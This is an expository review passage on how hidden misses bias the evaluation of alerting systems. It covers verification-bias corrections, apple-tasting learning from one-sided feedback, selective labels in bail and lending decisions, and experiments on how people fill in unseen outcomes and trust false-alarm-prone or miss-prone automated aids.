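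In simulations where 60% of people received the reference standard, the estimates were about as unreliable as when fewer people did, because almost none of those checked had low scores. Likewise, if the estimated hit rate of an alerting system depends on a few checked cases in which no alert was raised, investigating every alert more thoroughly does not improve the estimate.

Published studies differ greatly in how much their corrected hit rates depend on the number of misses found. One study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer found no misses among the women it checked and reported a corrected hit rate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%. A heart-scan study with 32 known misses reported 65%, which would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

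Sometimes nobody can check a negative result. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a PET scan that looks for distant spread of oesophageal cancer. A surgeon can take a sample from a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan shows no bright spot, the surgeon has nowhere to sample.

In other cases, researchers check negative results with a weaker method. One study tested whether doctors could rule out a broken elbow by asking the patient to straighten the arm. Patients who could not do it had an X-ray. Most of those who could were telephoned about a week later and had an X-ray only if they still had problems, so small fractures were easier to miss in this group. However, 181 patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the negative predictive value (NPV) fell below the 97% that doctors wanted before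 relying on the test. If doctors had ordered those X-rays because they were worried about the elbows, the correction would have been too large.

Undiscovered cases can also bias a comparison between two tests. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* considers trials in which every patient takes both tests. If a patient with the disease scores below the referral threshold on both and develops no symptoms, the trial records that patient as healthy. The resulting bias can lead researchers to choose the worse test.

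### Learning only from alerts

The Begg and Greenes method corrects an estimate after the fact. Other researchers have studied how well a system can learn if it receives no feedback on its misses. In *Apple tasting*, Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) named the problem after someone who judges apples one at a time and learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting an apple corresponds to giving an alert, which someone then checks, and discarding it corresponds to staying silent.

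Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Take a rule that would make at most F false alarms and M misses if it learned the truth after every case. Long and colleagues showed how to convert it into a rule that learns only from its alerts and makes, over T cases, an expected number of mistakes no greater than:

F + 2 × √(T × M)

The converted rule sometimes has to alert on a case it believes to be harmless. If it does so with probability q, it gives up to qT extra false alarms over T cases. If full feedback would have limited it to M misses, it now makes about M / q, because it can repeat a mistake until one of these exploratory alerts reveals it. The total of qT + M / q is smallest when q = √(M / T). With 10,000 cases and M = 4, the rule should alert on 2% of the cases it would have left silent, and it may then make 200 extra false alarms and 200 misses.

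The result holds for any order of cases, even one an opponent chooses to make learning as hard as possible. But it requires that one of the rules the learner is considering classifies every case correctly.

One-sided feedback is especially limiting when events are rare. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. In the first, exactly one item in an infinite catalogue is dangerous. With full feedback, the learner stays silent, misses the dangerous item once and never makes another mistake. If it gets feedback only when it alerts, it learns nothing by staying silent, but testing items produces false alarms, so the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to √T. In the second problem, every item except one is dangerous. The learner can alert every time until its first false alarm identifies the exception, so it makes only one mistake.

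Raman and colleagues also proved bounds for cases where no rule is always right. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and one-sided feedback adds no more to them than full feedback would, up to a logarithmic factor. The severe penalty therefore applies to problems that would be easy with full feedback.

Until recently, nearly all methods for this problem relied on random exploration. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can solve any learnable problem without randomness, although its bound on the number of mistakes is larger for some problems. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* proposes a method that decides when to explore by measuring how uncertain each prediction is. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner can choose the order of the cases, but it still gets no feedback after predicting that a case is negative.

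These results apply to a learner that can give an alert even when it predicts that nothing is wrong, which few buyers of a fire alarm would accept. The operator can get the same information by checking some of the periods without an alert, which requires an inspection each time instead of a false alarm. The bounds also treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the best amount of exploration would be different if a miss were worse.

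### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels for data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which introduced the term, uses bail as an example. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases him. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as a closely related problem.

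In the bail example, the hidden errors are false alarms. If a judge detains someone who would have returned, there is no evidence of a mistake, but if he releases someone who then disappears, the mistake is obvious. A judge who detains too many people will therefore look better than he is, as will a system that misses too many events. Which kind of error stays hidden depends on which decision prevents people from seeing the outcome.

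*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants the most lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm removes those it rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released fail to return to court. This avoids guessing at unseen outcomes, but the comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases at random.

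Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that a randomised trial can measure the difference in error rates between two ways of making decisions, even if it cannot measure either rate. They applied this result to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score and recommendation in about half of some 1,900 bail hearings, chosen at random. The judges' decisions matched the recommendation slightly more often when they saw it, but their misclassification rate did not change.

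The same reasoning works for alerting systems. Suppose an organisation randomly assigns 20,000 cases to two alerting systems, A and B, with 10,000 each. Each group contains about 200 events, though the organisation doesn't know that number, and every event is either a hit or a miss. If A has 190 hits and B has 110, B must have about 80 more misses than A, even if nobody has discovered any of them. Chance would typically move the difference by about 17. The organisation cannot tell from this comparison whether the systems missed 10 and 90 events or 110 and 190. The comparison is valid only if staff correctly check every alert and the choice of system doesn't affect whether an event occurs.

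Organisations often want to test new software on old records, which is harder. Suppose an organisation has been using B, none of B's misses has come to light, and A would have alerted on all 120 cases that B did, 110 of which were real events. A also alerts on 160 cases where B was silent. Half of these are real events, but the organisation has recorded all 160 as harmless. Because the 80 events that B missed are counted as false alarms, A's PPV will seem to be 110 / 280, or 39%, when it is really 190 / 280, or 68%.

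An evaluator who treats those 160 outcomes as unknown can say only that A's PPV is between 39% and 96%. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, had the same problem when working on software for small loans. The lender's records showed what happened when a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but not when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved.

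Ben-Michael and colleagues derived the narrowest bounds possible for such comparisons without further assumptions. In Dane County, these bounds were narrow enough to show that following the risk-score recommendations automatically would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did, both for failure to appear and for new violent crime. The width of the bounds depends on how many cases have an outcome that the old decision concealed but the new system's decision would reveal. D'Amour points out that combining both halves of a randomised trial leaves fewer such cases than using either half alone.

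Estimating a single figure instead of a range requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of which outcomes to observe must be unrelated to the outcomes, and every type of case must have some chance of being observed. The first fails if, for example, a judge responds to a defendant's unrecorded behaviour in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

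The second assumption is just as doubtful. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts find certain cases easy and always make the decision that hides their outcomes, cases of that kind never enter the data. The same gap appears in an alerting system if operators never check silences that look normal. Even a large collection of checked silences then contains no information about events that look normal, and reweighting the data cannot supply it.

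The problem becomes harder when an organisation retrains a system on the outcomes of its own decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a system that reveals an outcome only when its score reaches a threshold, and whose predictions change the population it scores next. If the system is retrained only on the revealed outcomes, it learns from a sample that its previous version selected. *Hidden Tails* (2026) starts from the range of risks consistent with the observed outcomes, and calculates which further outcomes would narrow that range most for the cost of obtaining them.

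## What people assume when no feedback arrives

The perceived NPV in the calculations above depends on the assumption that operators count a silence as correct until they learn otherwise. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption in experiments where people judged a series of cases without an alerting system and never learned what would have happened in the cases they turned down.

### Why confidence outlasts poor judgement

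By the late 1970s, psychologists had plenty of evidence that people, including experts, were bad at clinical judgement and at estimating probabilities. In some clinical settings, their predictions had no validity. People were still very confident in their judgement, and in *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) tried to explain why experience had not corrected them.

People usually make a judgement to choose an action, and later use the outcome to decide how good the judgement was. To do this properly, they would have to compare the cases they favoured with the cases they did not. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that people have difficulty looking for evidence against their own hypotheses. Acting on a judgement can also make that evidence impossible to get.

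Suppose a manager with no ability to judge applicants hires 50 out of 100, and 80 of the 100 would do the job well. About 40 of the 50 hires succeed, so the manager sees a success rate of 80%. About 40 of the 50 rejected applicants would have succeeded too, but the manager has no way to learn this, and so cannot discover that the choices were no better than chance.

Einhorn and Hogarth's model of confidence accounts for experience and for the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. If only frequency counted, the manager's 40 successes would outweigh the 10 failures, and further hiring would widen the gap. But a disastrous hire might count for more than several good ones. In a later review, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) compare evidence to a picture in which people see confirming evidence as the figure and leave whatever might contradict them in the background.

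The manager looks competent because most applicants are good. When events are rare, the visible record can look much worse, as with the gun-detection software in Baltimore County. Einhorn and Hogarth's account therefore does not imply that operators will trust every system whose misses they cannot see. It fits System B better than System A, because a larger share of B's alerts are correct.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

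When people never learn how a case turned out, they can ignore it, or they can guess the outcome and remember the guess. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) ran an experiment to find out which people do, reported in *Constructivist Coding*. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) describes the experiment in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* and tries to reproduce its results in a simulation.

Sixty-four participants saw descriptions of companies and selected the ones they expected to make a profit. Each description gave four characteristics, such as the number of staff, on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcome depended on all four, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half the companies were profitable. One group of 32 judged 120 companies and learned every outcome. The other 32 judged 240 companies and learned the outcome only for those they selected, so a participant who selected half of them would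 also see 120 outcomes. Both groups then judged another 60 companies without feedback.

In this final test, the group with full feedback selected 52% of the companies (95% confidence interval 44–60%), and the group with selective feedback selected 33% (26–41%).

Suppose a participant selects 79 of 240 companies, and 60 of the 79 are profitable. Of the 161 rejected companies, 60 are also profitable, but the participant never learns this. If the participant remembers only the companies with known outcomes, 76% of those are profitable, and the participant should become more willing to select. If the participant also remembers all 161 rejected companies as unprofitable, only 60 of the 240, or 25%, seem profitable, and the participant should become more cautious, as the real participants were.

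Elwin and colleagues propose that when feedback is missing, people store the case in memory with the outcome they think most likely, which they call constructivist coding. Someone who rejected a company because they expected a loss would store it as a loss. A model based on this idea predicted that the group with selective feedback would select 34% of the companies, and the group actually selected 33%.

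However, Elwin and colleagues also found that selective feedback did not impair performance, contrary to a common concern. This makes sense because people with some skill are usually right about the cases they reject, so filling in the expected outcome adds more correct memories than wrong ones. The imaginary participant would be right about 101 of the 161. But the participants with selective feedback had judged twice as many companies in training, so the comparison does not show that they would learn as well from the same number of cases.

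Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while the kind of error changes greatly. In the standard model with a sensitivity of 1 and events in half of the cases, the best threshold gives a positive decision in 50% of cases and is right in 69% of them. Raising the threshold until only 33% of decisions are positive reduces accuracy only to 67%, but it reduces the hit rate from 69% to 50%. The participants' sensitivity may have been different, so this example is only an illustration. Such a change may be harmless when choosing companies, but it would be dangerous in a job where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

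### Memories of outcomes nobody saw

Constructivist coding builds on a theory in which people judge a new case by comparing it with similar ones they remember. In one version, the judged probability that an insect is dangerous equals its total similarity to the remembered dangerous insects, divided by its total similarity to all remembered insects. A guess stored as a fact counts as much as an outcome the person saw.

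Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Experience and Pseudo-Experience*, looked for such memories in people who had never received feedback. They paired 40 students and assigned one in each pair the role of teacher and the other the role of student. Both judged how poisonous various types of a fictitious "Death Bug" were, on a scale from 50 to 60 parts per million, using features such as leg length. The teacher learned the correct answer after each of 220 judgements and wrote instructions for the student after every 55. The student, in another room, used these instructions but never learned a correct answer from the experimenters.

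Both then judged all 16 types of bug, including five they had not seen in training. A student who only applied the rules should judge unfamiliar bugs as well as familiar ones, while one who drew on remembered bugs should do better on the familiar ones. Drawing on memory should also make answers too moderate for the most and least poisonous bugs, because neither had appeared in training.

The students' judgements showed both signs of relying on remembered bugs. Six of the 20 teachers had included examples in their instructions, but the other 14 teachers' students also showed the effect on a combined measure. The students had apparently stored the bugs along with the answers they had worked out for themselves. Olsson and Juslin call this pseudo-experience, because a belief that came from a rule now seems to have concrete cases behind it. Students differed greatly, and some seemed to use only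 the rules.

Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin (2010), in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, compared constructivist coding with rival hypotheses in three experiments. They varied whether feedback was missing because of the participant's decision or because of the outcome. A memory model similar to Olsson and Juslin's fitted the data best on the assumption that people had stored each missing outcome as the one they thought most likely.

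People do not always react to missing feedback this way. In *Nonreactive testing*, participants learned which foods gave a fictitious patient allergic reactions. When the researchers withheld feedback for a block of cases, the participants' ratings did not change. In another experiment, the researchers made the missing information part of the story and displayed a question mark in place of the outcome. The ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. A further experiment found that this shift was mainly due to the question mark.

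The unchanged ratings are compatible with constructivist coding, since storing the expected outcome would not contradict an existing belief. The move towards the middle is harder to reconcile with it, because participants who had filled in the expected reactions should have stayed at least as certain as before. A visible reminder that the outcome is unknown therefore seems to make people less likely to treat their guess as a fact.

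### A threshold that only moves up

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation shows how counting unanswered decisions as correct could produce the caution that Elwin and colleagues observed. The simulated person gives each case a score and makes a positive decision if the score reaches a threshold. Half of the cases are real events, with an average score of 1, and the other half are harmless, with an average score of 0. The standard deviation is 1 in both groups.

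A correct decision has a payoff of 1 and an error has a payoff of −1. After each decision, the simulated person compares the payoff they think they got with the best one available. If it falls short, the threshold moves towards the score of that case:

change in threshold = (x − threshold) / t

The larger t is, the more slowly the person adjusts. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and t is 50. A false alarm with a score of 1.5 raises the threshold to 0.52, while a miss with a score of −0.5 lowers it to 0.48. With full feedback, these movements balance out at 0.5, which is the best threshold in this setting. The simulation reaches it even when the threshold starts at −2, where the person says yes to nearly everything.

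With selective feedback, which Ghaffarzadegan calls conditional feedback, the person learns nothing after a negative decision and has to assume something about it. The parameter p is the share of these unanswered decisions that the person treats as wrong. It has nothing to do with the base rate, for which the threshold formula earlier also used the letter p. The perceived payoff of an unanswered negative is:

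perceived payoff = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If p = 0, this payoff is always 1, the maximum, so the person sees no shortfall after a negative decision and leaves the threshold where it is, even if the case was a miss. A false alarm still causes a shortfall, and because its score is above the threshold, it moves the threshold up. The threshold can therefore only rise. As it does, the person makes fewer false alarms and it rises more slowly, but each new false alarm still raises it further.

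If p is above zero, negative decisions that get no feedback pull the threshold down, more strongly as p increases. At p = 1, the person treats every negative decision as an error and ends up with a threshold that is far too low. At some value of p between 0 and 1, the two mistakes cancel and the person makes positive decisions at the right rate.

Ghaffarzadegan then ran the simulation 2,000 times for each of two values of t, varying the sensitivity and p, to find settings that would reproduce the result of the company experiment. The runs that ended with between 30% and 36% positive decisions mostly had a low p. For example, p = 0 worked with a sensitivity of 1.5 and t = 30. But a wide range of other values of p could also produce the result if the sensitivity and t changed with them. The simulation therefore supports the idea that people underestimate their misses, but it cannot show that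 they assume there are none.

The learning rule also works poorly when real events are rare. It finds the best threshold here because harmless cases and real events are equally common, which makes the upward and downward movements symmetrical. If events made up a fifth of cases, the rule would settle at about 0.94 even with full feedback, while the threshold with the fewest errors is about 1.89, so the simulated person would give far too many false alarms.

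People may not store a threshold that could drift. *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026) examines the effects of delayed feedback and reports evidence against most models that assume a stored threshold. Constructivist coding does not need one, because remembering many rejected companies as unprofitable would make people cautious anyway.

### When events are rare

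Later experiments suggest the effect depends on the base rate. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, used base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. At 50% and 80%, participants who got feedback only after positive decisions made systematically fewer positive decisions than participants who got full feedback. At 20%, they ended up making about as many, but took longer to reach that level. After 300 learning trials, participants with full feedback performed only slightly better.

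A third group received what Stewart and colleagues call partial feedback, which was nearly as good as full feedback at base rates of 50% and 80%. The lower rate of positive decisions therefore probably comes from the link between decisions and feedback, not just from having less feedback.

In *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower (2018) used a task closer to alerting. Participants decided which passengers to search at a security checkpoint and learned nothing about those they let through. Again, selective feedback led participants to search fewer passengers when the base rate of real targets was moderate or high, but it led them to search more when only 10% were real targets. Participants performed slightly better with full feedback.

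Holzworth and colleagues describe the extra searching as a more exploratory strategy, and say that one explanation may not cover all their results. People may search more when searching is their only way to learn. Or they may assume roughly the same share of errors whatever the base rate. In the standard model with a sensitivity of 1, about 31% of negative decisions at the best threshold are misses when the base rate is 50%, but only about 10% when it is 10%. Someone who always assumed 20% would trust negative decisions too much at the 50% base rate and too little at the 10% base rate.

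These results weaken any simple claim that people count every unanswered "no" as correct, especially for alerting systems, most of which look for events much rarer than 10%. They show that constructivist coding does not always make people more cautious about saying "yes", but they do not refute it in general.

People's aims also affect what they learn. In both experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012), participants chose between job applicants and got no feedback on those they rejected. Participants who hired fewer people came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable, as constructivist coding predicts. They hired relatively few people and kept their mistaken beliefs when the task was to perform well, but when it was to learn, they hired more, got a more representative sample and corrected those beliefs. They responded sensibly to the outcomes they saw but had difficulty allowing for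 the ones they did not see.

### From one's own decisions to a machine's silence

Participants in the selective-feedback experiments made the negative decisions themselves and could change their own threshold. An operator has to interpret a machine's decision, often without having looked at the case, and often cannot adjust the system's threshold. We can therefore infer little about operators from the changes in how many companies participants selected or how many passengers they searched. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation has the same limitation, because it models someone adjusting their own decisions.

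Constructivist coding could still apply, because a person can guess the most likely outcome of a case regardless of who decided it. Suppose System B's operator makes such a guess after each of the system's 9,880 silences. The best guess is always that there was no event, and it is right 99.09% of the time. But the operator would then count zero misses when there were actually 90. Moderate distrust of the system would not change this, because the operator would guess that there was an event only if they thought a silence was more likely to be wrong than right.

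An operator could avoid the mistake by remembering each silence along with its small chance of being wrong. If that chance were correctly set at 0.91%, the expected number of misses would be 90. Henriksson and colleagues' results suggest that people store only the most likely outcome and lose the small chance of error. But their participants were making their own judgements, so the results do not show that people store a machine's silences the same way.

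Stewart and colleagues suggest, based on simulations, that participants in the experiments may instead have been overconfident when they received no feedback. This explanation would apply less well to machines, because people who are overconfident about their own decisions need not be overconfident about a machine's. In the quality-control task described earlier, Douer and Meyer's students rated themselves above an alert system that was just as good as they were. If participants' overconfidence in themselves explains the selective-feedback results, operators could trust a system's silence much less than those results imply.

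Some experiments come closer to the operator's position. The students in Olsson and Juslin's study relied on rules written by someone else and still treated the resulting answers as experience. An operator whose training materials explain that silence means safety might do the same, although the students at least examined each bug. In some of Henriksson and colleagues' experiments, feedback depended on the outcome and not on the participant's decision. The evidence there also favoured constructivist coding, so people can fill in missing feedback even when their own decisions did not cause the gap.

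In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants selected examples of successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their beliefs. This suggests that operators might fail to correct for missing evidence even when they know some misses stay hidden. However, the participants knew that every company in the examples had succeeded, so they had no missing outcomes to fill in.

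Einhorn and Hogarth describe an experiment in which Fischhoff and colleagues gave car mechanics and novices a diagnostic checklist of possible reasons for a car's malfunction. The list looked comprehensive, and even the mechanics tended to overlook the possibility that it left some causes out, as the novices did. People can compare a checklist with what they know about cars, but the operator of an alerting system may have no independent information about a case in which the system stayed silent.

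In the company and checkpoint tasks, participants also saw distinct cases and had to give an answer for each. A smoke detector that stays silent all night gives its owner no such cases. The owner may not remember that night as evidence of anything, and would then judge the detector by its alerts and any fires they knew it had missed. Constructivist coding seems more likely when a system displays "no target" for each image and the operator has to accept or reject the result. Even then, the display shows an answer, whereas the allergy experiment showed a question mark, so the operator gets no reminder that nobody has checked.

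## Trust experiments in which both kinds of error are made equally visible

If operators trust a false-alarm-prone system less only because they hear about more of its errors, the difference should disappear when they hear about every error. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by telling participants after each case whether they got it right. In the notation used earlier, this sets both discovery rates, a and b, to 1, so the operators of Systems A and B would each know of 100 errors. If false alarms still reduce trust more than misses do, unequal discovery cannot be the whole explanation.

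Even with equal trust, a fully informed operator should comply less with A than with B, because more of A's alerts are false, and should rely on A more. Researchers therefore try to make alerts unreliable for one group and silences equally unreliable for another, then compare the harm. They also look for spillover, where false alarms reduce reliance or misses reduce compliance. By Meyer's analysis, neither should happen. If the two errors differed only in visibility, any spillover should be about equally strong in both directions once both errors are equally visible.

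To make silences as unreliable as alerts, an experiment needs about as many real events as harmless cases. At the 2% base rate of Systems A and B, about a third of A's alerts are false, but even a device that never sounds is wrong in only 2% of its silences. No silence could therefore be as unreliable as those alerts. For this reason, events in these experiments often occur in half of the trials, which makes the comparison fair but the conditions unlike those of most real alerting.

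### Thirty-two errors in 80 trials

Earlier experiments with simulated drone flights had given some evidence that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, but participants typically saw only two or three errors of one kind. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) showed their participants many more errors in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which *Human Factors* published in 2007.

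Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. A bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds. The students had to combine the two and press a key if the value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. In three of the four groups, an automated aid played a synthesised voice saying "one" when it detected a failure.

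Each student did 20 practice trials and 80 experimental trials of 30 seconds, and half of the experimental trials contained a failure. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that made 32 errors each. The researchers told students whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect. After each trial, the screen flashed green if the student's response was correct and red if it was wrong.

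| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students agreed with hits | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with correct rejections | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with false alarms | – | 35% | – |
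| Students agreed with misses | – | – | 5% |
| Response time after a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students who used the miss-prone aid did not trust it too much. They went along with only 5% of its misses, or between one and two of the 32, and reported the failure themselves in the rest. They even reported failures in 18% of the trials in which the aid was correctly silent. These students learned of the aid's misses, so the result fits the idea that operators overrate a miss-prone system when they don't learn of its misses.

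Users of the false-alarm-prone aid did worse. They agreed with about 11 of its 32 false alarms. After a correct alert, they took four times as long to respond as users of the perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials. Multiplying the agreement rates by the number of trials gives about 15 wrong answers out of 80 for a typical user of the false-alarm-prone aid and about 9 for a user of the miss-prone one.

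Misses did not slow responses to alerts, but false alarms also affected what users did when there was no alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Their tracking suffered even before any alert, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and less than 140 for both the group with the perfect aid and the group with none. With only eight students in one group and seven in the other, the difference between 243 and 182 could have been due to chance.

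Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more harmful than misses overall, and their data support this for the gauge task. The spillover is harder to interpret because the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and only 8 for the miss-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues point out that so many spoken interruptions could have disrupted tracking even if nobody distrusted the aid. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid also knew that an alert was almost certain within seconds and that they would then have to read a difficult gauge, so some may have looked at it early. The researchers doubt this because looking early should have made responses faster, but responses were slower.

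Both errors were observable, but false alarms were more salient. A student heard a false alarm as soon as it happened and could check it against the gauge. A miss made no sound, and a student who overlooked it learned of it only when the screen flashed red at the end of the trial. The flash gave feedback on the student's answer, not the aid's, so the student had to remember what the aid had done. Dixon and colleagues suggest this difference in salience as one possible reason for the spillover. If false alarms are striking and annoying, people may decide that the aid is bad and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silences.

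### Errors as text messages

In Rice and McCarley's (2011) *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, young adults searched simulated X-ray images of baggage with help from an automated aid. Every trial began with a text message giving the aid's judgement and ended with another giving feedback, so a miss appeared on the screen as a written statement, just as a false alarm did.

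In their first experiment, participants still performed worse with a false-alarm-prone aid than with an equally reliable miss-prone one, and used it less. In the second, the researchers worded the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, and the gap narrowed. They conclude that the two kinds of error differ in cognitive salience, meaning how much weight people give them even when both are equally easy to perceive.

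The first experiment is the most direct evidence that the extra distrust caused by false alarms is not entirely due to people noticing them more often. Its misses were also unusually likely to damage trust, because the aid displayed a false statement each time it missed something, whereas a smoke detector that misses a fire stays silent. Participants still judged the false alarms more harshly than the misses.

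The second experiment makes it unlikely that the penalty is a fixed response to unnecessary alerts, because rewording these alerts reduced the penalty even though the aid judged the baggage no more accurately than before. What the screen displayed also made a difference in the allergy experiment described earlier.

McCarley later tried to reproduce the effect and largely failed. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) again used simulated baggage screening, this time to test whether people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. Participants worked either alone or with an aid prone to one kind of error. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets readily, others to report them cautiously, and others to be neutral.

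Participants still reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, whichever behaviour the points rewarded. But there was no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on speed or accuracy. The faster reports would be expected even without a special penalty for false alarms, because a miss-prone aid's alerts are more often right, so its users have less reason to hesitate.

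It would be unwise to treat the penalty as a reliable feature of how people respond to visible errors. Bartlett and McCarley tried to repeat the finding with errors that looked alike and failed, even though McCarley had co-written both of the earlier studies. One failure doesn't prove that the effect is absent, especially if it is small.

### When a system makes both kinds of error

The aids in Dixon and colleagues' study made only one kind of error, so it may have been unusually obvious which of their outputs to doubt. In a 2012 conference paper, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested systems that made both kinds.

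Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits and decided whether a 3 was among them. Half of the images contained a 3. The students saw each image for two seconds, gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. In two blocks of 100 trials, a red or green cue before each image indicated "threat" or "no threat". Two shorter blocks had no cue. The students received feedback after every trial.

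The researchers divided the students into four groups. For two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. For the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%. This let them test both whether misses affected compliance, by comparing the first two groups, and whether false alarms affected reliance, by comparing the other two.

To measure compliance and reliance, Wiczorek and colleagues calculated each student's own threshold for answering "threat":

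c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, and both rates refer to the student's answers. A higher c means that the student needs stronger evidence before answering "threat". The researchers then compared thresholds with and without cues:

compliance = c without a cue − c after a red cue

reliance = c after a green cue − c without a cue

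Suppose a student without cues detects 70% of the threats and gives false alarms on 30% of the harmless images, so that c is 0. If those figures fall to 50% and 10% after a green cue, c rises to 0.64, and reliance is also 0.64. If they stay at 70% and 30%, reliance is zero, because the student is answering as if the cue were not there.

That is roughly what happened in the group with a PPV of 75%. These students showed no measurable reliance on green cues, although these cues were right nine times out of ten. The group with a PPV of 95% did rely on them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). In the other two groups, lowering the NPV from 95% to 75% had no significant effect on compliance.

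The predictive values and the base rate imply that, in 100 trials, the system with the lower PPV would make about 15 false alarms and 4 misses, and the one with the higher PPV about 2 false alarms and 5 misses. Apparently because of the false alarms, students ignored the lower-PPV system's green cues, although it missed slightly fewer threats. A general dislike of inaccurate systems cannot by itself explain this, because users of the system with the lower NPV complied with its red cues even though it was just as inaccurate overall, with about 15 misses and 4 false alarms.

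The three researchers later published a fuller analysis of the experiment that included response times. Green cues sped up students' correct "no threat" answers by 0.94 seconds when the PPV was 95%, but by only 0.42 seconds when it was 75%. Again, the NPV had no significant effect on responses to red cues. But when students rated their confidence in each decision, false alarms did not affect their confidence after green cues, and misses did not affect it after red cues. False alarms may therefore have changed what students did after a green cue without changing how sure they felt.

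The statistical evidence is weaker than the neat pattern suggests. Each group had only 15 students, so a modest effect of misses on compliance could have gone undetected. A significant effect in one comparison and a non-significant one in another also do not establish that the two effects differ in size. *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (Rice, 2009) had found that misses do affect compliance. Its participants searched aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms reduced compliance a good deal and reliance somewhat, while misses reduced reliance a good deal and compliance somewhat. One would expect this symmetrical spillover if neither kind of error had a special status.

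The students also trusted every system too little, even though they saw every error. With the two less accurate systems, their sensitivity in the final block averaged 1.46, although they could have reached 1.93 by copying the cue and ignoring the image. With the two more accurate systems, they averaged 2.39 and could have reached 3.03 the same way.

### Why the penalty might survive

Even if false alarms reduce trust more than misses do when every error is announced, visibility could still have a large effect. In an invented example, each false alarm an operator knows about reduces trust by 10 units and each known miss reduces it by 8, a difference of 2 when every error is announced. If the operator hears of every false alarm but only one miss in ten, the average miss reduces trust by 0.8 units and the difference grows to 9.2. A study that announces every error can detect only the difference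 of 2. Measuring the other 7.2 units requires comparing groups that differ in how visible their misses are.

Wiczorek and colleagues argue that simple visibility cannot explain their results, because participants received a cue and then feedback in every aided trial. They suggest two other explanations.

One explanation is that people pay more attention to events that come with an alert, so the failures among those events are more vivid. Eye movements recorded during simulated drone flights are consistent with this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared two kinds of aid that were both 60% reliable, one biased towards false alarms and the other towards misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, high false-alarm rates drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, although the study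 was too small for strong conclusions. But pilots have to look at the gauges to check an alert, so a shift in gaze doesn't prove that they remember false alarms better.

The effect of neutral wording in Rice and McCarley's second experiment is better evidence for an explanation based on attention or cognitive salience. Rewording a message does not change how much harm a missed weapon would do, but it could easily change how noticeable an error is.

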